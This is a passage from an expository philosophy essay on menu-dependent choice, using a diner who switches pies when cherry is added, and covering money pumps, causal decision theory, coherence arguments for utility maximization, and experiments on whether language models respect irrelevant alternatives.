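Perhaps the diner has no preference between apple and blueberry. *Picking and Choosing*, which Morgenbesser wrote with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit and published in *Social Research* in 1977, discusses this situation. People choose when they have a reason to take one option over another, and they pick when they are indifferent between the options but want one of them. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone who holds out a bowl of apparently identical sweets and lets us take only one. We would rather have a sweet than nothing, but we have no reason to take any particular one.

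A diner who likes apple and blueberry equally, and both more than cherry, could pick apple the first time and blueberry the second, since either pie is an acceptable choice from either menu.

But this does not fit the words "in that case", which make the cherry a reason for switching to blueberry. Someone who is picking has no reason to take blueberry over apple, so he might instead say "actually, make it blueberry". At most, the cherry could interrupt him and prompt him to pick again. That would explain why he reconsidered but not why he took blueberry, since he would be just as likely to stay with apple.

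We could check whether he is indifferent by adding a little free cream to the apple pie. If he is indifferent and likes cream, he should then take apple from both menus. If he still can't decide, he may have what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a preferential gap, meaning he neither prefers one pie to the other nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one pie need not create a preference in someone with a gap, so he might still take either. But the cherry gives him no more reason to take the blueberry than it gave the indifferent diner.

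### Describing the options more finely

The defences from information and norms both rely on describing the options in more detail than the menu does. "Steak" becomes good steak or bad steak, and "an apple" becomes the last apple or one of two. But a less reasonable person seems free to do the same. The diner could insist that "apple when cherry is available" is a different dessert from "apple when cherry is not available", and say the same about blueberry. His two menus would then have no options in common, so contraction consistency would not apply to them, and any pattern of choices would pass.

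Bhattacharyya and colleagues limit such redescriptions to the features that the person's criteria refer to. If two menus don't differ in those features, taking an apple from one is the same as taking an apple from the other. This approach restores consistency in the examples from Sen and from Luce and Raiffa. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that it does not answer Sen's argument, because we need to know the person's motives before we can judge whether the choices are reasonable.

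Gustafsson has a stricter answer, the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*. We should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. A difference the person cares about therefore makes the outcomes distinct only if caring about it is rational.

He applies this to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular, but the person explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If we separate the two ways of staying at home, we get an ordinary ranking from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

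Now suppose the person also prefers mountaineering to "home instead of Rome". The preferences are circular again, but no choice could reveal this, because anyone who can choose mountaineering has an alternative to home other than Rome. Describing the options this finely therefore seems to make the circularity impossible to test in practice.

Gustafsson replies that the person may rationally care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such. "Home instead of Rome" is therefore the same outcome as "home without being a coward", and someone can face a choice between that and mountaineering, for example when an avalanche warning means that nobody would think it cowardly to stay at home. If the person then stays at home, they have an ordinary ranking and really do care about cowardice. If they still prefer the mountains, their preferences run in a circle, and a series of trades could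 exploit them.

The principle has trouble with differences too small to notice. Suppose a person can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with three, but can't tell coffee with two lumps from either. If rationality requires indifference whenever there is no noticeable difference, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that one lump and two do differ noticeably, though indirectly, because of the two, only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

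Deciding what it is rational to care about is harder, because Gustafsson's principle doesn't settle it. It would be strange to enjoy an apple pie less merely because there is a cherry pie in the kitchen, but people do care about what they have turned down. Someone fasting values going without food that was available. The principle allows some appeals to the rest of the menu, but it requires the diner to name a difference that matters, and in the joke he mentions only the cherry pie. Better baking would be enough, as would avoiding the most expensive dessert.

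## Whether the diner can be made to lose money

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational, and the diner's pattern looks easy to exploit.

Suppose the diner has a slice of blueberry pie and the kitchen is out of cherry. The waitress offers to swap his slice for apple if he pays a cent. He prefers apple when there are only two pies, so he pays, as long as the difference is worth more than a cent to him. She then says cherry is back and offers him blueberry for another cent, and he pays again. He now has the pie he started with and is two cents poorer. If she takes the cherry away again, she can repeat both offers, and a hundred rounds would cost him $2.

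The money pump fails against a diner who took the cherry pie as a sign of good baking. He still prefers blueberry after the cherry runs out, so he declines the apple. If he had started with apple, he would have paid one cent to switch to blueberry and then made no further trades.

### A diner who looks ahead

The pump also needs a diner who treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a convincing pump must work on someone who knows the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to a better-informed trader need not show irrationality. Such a person can use *foresight*, also called backward induction. They work out what they would do at the last offer, then use that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the first.

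If the waitress announces one full lap, the diner can see that he would buy the blueberry back at the second offer. At the first offer, he is therefore really choosing between blueberry for nothing and blueberry for two cents. He declines the apple, and when the cherry returns he already has the pie he wants. He can avoid losing money by the same reasoning for any number of full laps she announces.

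People whose preferences run in a circle can also avoid the standard money pump by looking ahead, but Gustafsson restores the pump by changing the order of the offers. In his Upfront Money Pump, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. The first offer is to pay a small sum, keep A and end the trading. If they decline, they can swap A for B, and if they decline that, they can swap A for C. They would accept the last offer because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B. They still prefer A after the small payment, so they pay, although they could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

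The diner need not have circular preferences, but a shorter pump of the same kind works on him. This time he has blueberry while cherry is still available. The waitress offers to leave him alone for a cent, or to swap his slice for cherry for free. If he declines both, she will take cherry off the menu and offer to swap his blueberry for apple for a cent. He knows he would accept, because he prefers apple when only apple and blueberry are available. He is therefore choosing among cherry for free and blueberry or apple for a cent. With all three pies to choose from, he takes blueberry, so he pays a cent to keep a slice he could have kept for nothing by declining every offer.

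A common objection to backward induction is that it assumes people will keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. This pump doesn't need that assumption. Suppose declining the first offer were rational. The diner could then expect to choose rationally at the second, where he would buy the apple. But that makes declining worse than paying for the blueberry, so declining was not rational. Gustafsson defends the Upfront Money Pump in a similar way. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid the assumption in a pump against people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse.

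The diner can still avoid losing money in two ways. He could be *resolute*, deciding at the start to decline every offer and then declining the apple even though he has come to prefer it. Or he could keep counting cherry as part of the menu after it has gone, because he could have had it earlier, and so prefer blueberry throughout. Gustafsson's argument excludes both with what he calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach. Many people find that plausible, but the diner has less reason than most to accept it. He already lets a pie he doesn't want affect his choice between two others, so it would be a small step to let a pie he can no longer have affect that choice too.

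The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proved in 2001 that a person can avoid money pumps without choosing consistently. Someone who never trades is safe from every pump, so safety alone is a weak test, but they also impose a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. They need two further conditions to derive choices that follow a ranking. Whether the diner can be made to lose money therefore depends on how he handles a sequence of offers, which his two orders don't reveal.

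### Paying to change boxes

Someone who follows a leading theory of rational choice can face the same trouble. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an option by what it would bring about. If choosing an option is merely evidence that the world is already in a good state, that doesn't count in the option's favour. Gallow tests the theory with a case called Utility Cycle, in which a person may take one of three boxes. A predictor has already filled them, and the payoffs depend on which box the predictor expected the person to take:

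| Box taken | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
| B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

Whichever box the person takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected that choice and a 10% chance that it expected each of the other two. These chances stay the same when one box is unavailable, because the predictor can still wrongly expect the person to take it.

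Suppose only A and B are available. For someone certain of taking A, the expected values are

A: 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = 0

B: 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 70

For someone certain of taking B, the expected payoffs are −$70 for A and $0 for B. B is $70 better whether the diner is certain of taking A, certain of taking B, or unsure, so a causal decision theorist takes B from {A, B}. By the same calculation, the theorist takes C from {B, C} and A from {A, C}. These choices form a cycle, as with Wedgwood's boxes, so any choice from all three options breaks contraction consistency.

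Gallow then adds an assistant who collects the box. After the person names a box, the assistant offers a single switch for $60, either from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. The third box is no longer available, and the prediction concerns the box the assistant finally takes. Switching is worth $70, so the person pays to switch whichever box they named first. Even if they know all this in advance, no first choice prevents it. The box they end up with has an 80% chance of paying nothing, a 10% chance of winning them $100 and a 10% chance of losing them $100, so over many rounds they lose an average of $60 per round. They could have had the same box for free by naming it first and refusing to switch.

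In another version, the person can pay $60 to change the order in which the boxes appear. If they don't pay, they may take A or go on to choose between B and C. They know they would then choose C, and they prefer A to C, so they would take A. If they pay, they may take B or go on to choose between A and C. They know they would then choose A, and they prefer B to A, so they would take B. They are therefore choosing between A for nothing and B for $60, and they pay. But they could have had B for free by not paying, declining A and then taking B, so, like the diner who pays to be left alone, they are paying only to protect themselves from their own later choice.

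Causal decision theorists usually reply, when their theory earns less money than a rival, that the predictor gave the rival's followers better boxes. Gallow points out that this reply fails here, because someone who was indifferent between the boxes in each pair would face exactly the same predictions and payoffs, and would keep the $60.

Even so, Gallow thinks the causal decision theorist is right about each pair. He denies that these choices violate independence, because choosing between A and B is not a smaller version of choosing among A, B and C. The natural view is that one decision is a smaller version of another if the shared options have the same payoffs and the same probabilities given each choice. Gallow also requires that the extra options not form a cycle with the old ones. When C is available, it gives a new reason to prefer A to B, because A beats C and C beats B. C is therefore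 relevant, and a principle about irrelevant alternatives doesn't apply to it.

He considers simpler ways to distinguish the two decisions, such as requiring the person to have the same probability of taking a given option in both. When A and B are the only boxes, the probabilities of taking them must add up to 1, so the requirement could be met only if the person had no chance of taking C from the larger menu. Independence would then almost never apply.

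Gallow's condition would excuse the diner if he preferred apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, but not if he liked cherry least, as the story suggests. It doesn't excuse every causal decision theorist either. In another of Gallow's cases, box F contains $50 if the predictor expected F, and box G contains $60 if the predictor expected G. Each is otherwise empty, and the predictions are again 80% reliable. Someone who starts out equally likely to take either box expects $25 from F and $30 from G, so G looks better. Now add F\*, which contains $50 whenever F does. Someone equally likely to take any of the three thinks there is a 60% chance that the predictor expected F or F\*. F is then worth $30 and G only $24. Someone who follows orthodox causal decision theory therefore switches from G to F when a duplicate of F is added, as the diner switches when cherry is added,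 even though there is no cycle in this case.

Gallow admits that redefining a smaller decision doesn't get the $60 back in Utility Cycle. He calls the loss an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", in which a person's successive selves each choose rationally but can't bind one another, like herders who overgraze a shared field. Someone able to commit to a plan could avoid the loss. If he is right, a predictable and avoidable loss doesn't prove that any of the choices leading to it was irrational.

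### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

A *coherence argument* uses losses of this kind to argue that an agent has reason to become a utility maximizer. The usual account of what a utility maximizer is comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome some probability, and has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
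- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

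An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

These axioms are about a relation that compares two lotteries without regard to the rest of the menu. The diner would need a separate relation for each menu, just as he needed two rankings, and each relation could satisfy all four axioms. The theorem would then give a utility function for each menu, but these functions could differ. Using a single relation for every menu assumes from the start that the menu makes no difference.

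One commenter in a forum discussion tried to derive that assumption by treating the chance to choose between two pies as an option. Choosing among three pies should then be the same as choosing between apple and the chance to pick blueberry or cherry. If the diner prefers blueberry to cherry, that chance is worth the same to him as a blueberry pie, so he should stay with apple. But the argument adds a requirement about how choices from different menus must relate, and a diner who takes blueberry has rejected that requirement.

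Another forum dispute is about the third axiom, which is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The usual money pump against someone who violates it has them pay to throw a switch and then pay to throw it back. One commenter argues that the axiom is not a real test of coherence, because the pump relies on the stated probabilities being correct. Someone who thinks that throwing the switch changes the probabilities might reasonably think it worth paying to throw. Someone points out in reply that the two sides only need to agree about one source of chance to construct the necessary bets. This dispute doesn't affect the diner's case, because he is certain to get the pie he orders.

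The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known version of the coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and end up with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. He also describes a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. No fixed exchange rate between the fruits can explain all her trades. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if an agent avoids such self-defeating behaviour, we can describe it as having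 consistent utilities.

He accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, even for a machine. But if a powerful AI system still had some circular preferences, humans might be unable to notice them. The system would look to us like a utility maximizer, so he thinks we may as well treat it as one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the four axioms and doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

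Thornley's main target is completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B that remains when A gets slightly worse. The agent might swap A for B, and then B for the worse version of A. But its preferences never require both swaps, and it can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. Thornley also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead.

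In the discussion that followed, one commenter offered a short theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any world to any other. If no series of moves back to the starting world costs the agent money, its preferences contain no cycle of three. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. The commenter thought Thornley had exaggerated the error, since informal statements of theorems often leave out assumptions such as completeness. They agreed that coherence alone doesn't establish that AI systems will be dangerous, because one would also have to argue that the systems will have goals.

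The commenter's theorem doesn't cover the diner either. In the theorem, the price of a swap depends only on the agent's current world and the world on offer, but the diner's price for swapping blueberry for apple also depends on whether cherry is available.

Thornley's policy would save the diner some money. In the original pump, he would buy the apple but refuse to buy back the blueberry he had given up, so he would lose one cent per lap instead of two. In the pump with the offer to leave him alone, he could decline to pay and then decline the apple, because he had ranked it below the blueberry when there were three pies. He would keep his blueberry for free. But he would have to refuse the apple at a moment when he prefers it, which Thornley's agent never has to do. The diner is therefore under more pressure to change than an agent with incomplete preferences. Still, he can relieve that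 pressure by keeping to a policy, and he would go on ordering apple when there are two pies and blueberry when there are three.

### Experiments with AI models

Yudkowsky's prediction is about very capable systems, but researchers have begun to test whether existing models change their choices when an option is added. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either, and measured how much the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed.

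A score of 1 on their index means the odds stayed the same. The models' averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. The models did much better on transitivity, with scores from 0.857 to 1.

This is a test of Luce's rule, which a model can break without switching its choice as the diner does. If its odds in favour of one portfolio fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, it still nearly always makes the same choice. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that the changes in odds mattered mainly when two portfolios were almost equally attractive. Some of the models with the largest shifts also strongly favoured particular positions on the list, so they may have been reacting to the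 layout as well as to the new portfolio. All twelve models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that do reason first.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, came closer to the diner's case. They studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making 299,463 calls to it. In one part, Jev classified 1,000 messages from bank customers, first choosing between the correct label and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers then added a third label.

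Jev's top choice changed for 5–6% of the messages when the new label was unrelated, random or similar to one of the others, and for 15% when it was a paraphrase of the wrong label. An unrelated label received at most 0.1% of the probability, so almost all the changes it produced were switches between the original two labels, like the diner's switch. Some of these switches probably occurred because Jev's answers vary even when it gets the same question twice. With the paraphrase, Jev sometimes chose the new label, which the diner's rule allows if the label is new in substance as well as wording.

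Neither experiment offered a model a series of trades, so neither shows that a model could be made to lose money. Rajput and colleagues made Jev's scores almost independent of the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. On this task, however, choosing the highest-scoring label then gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.
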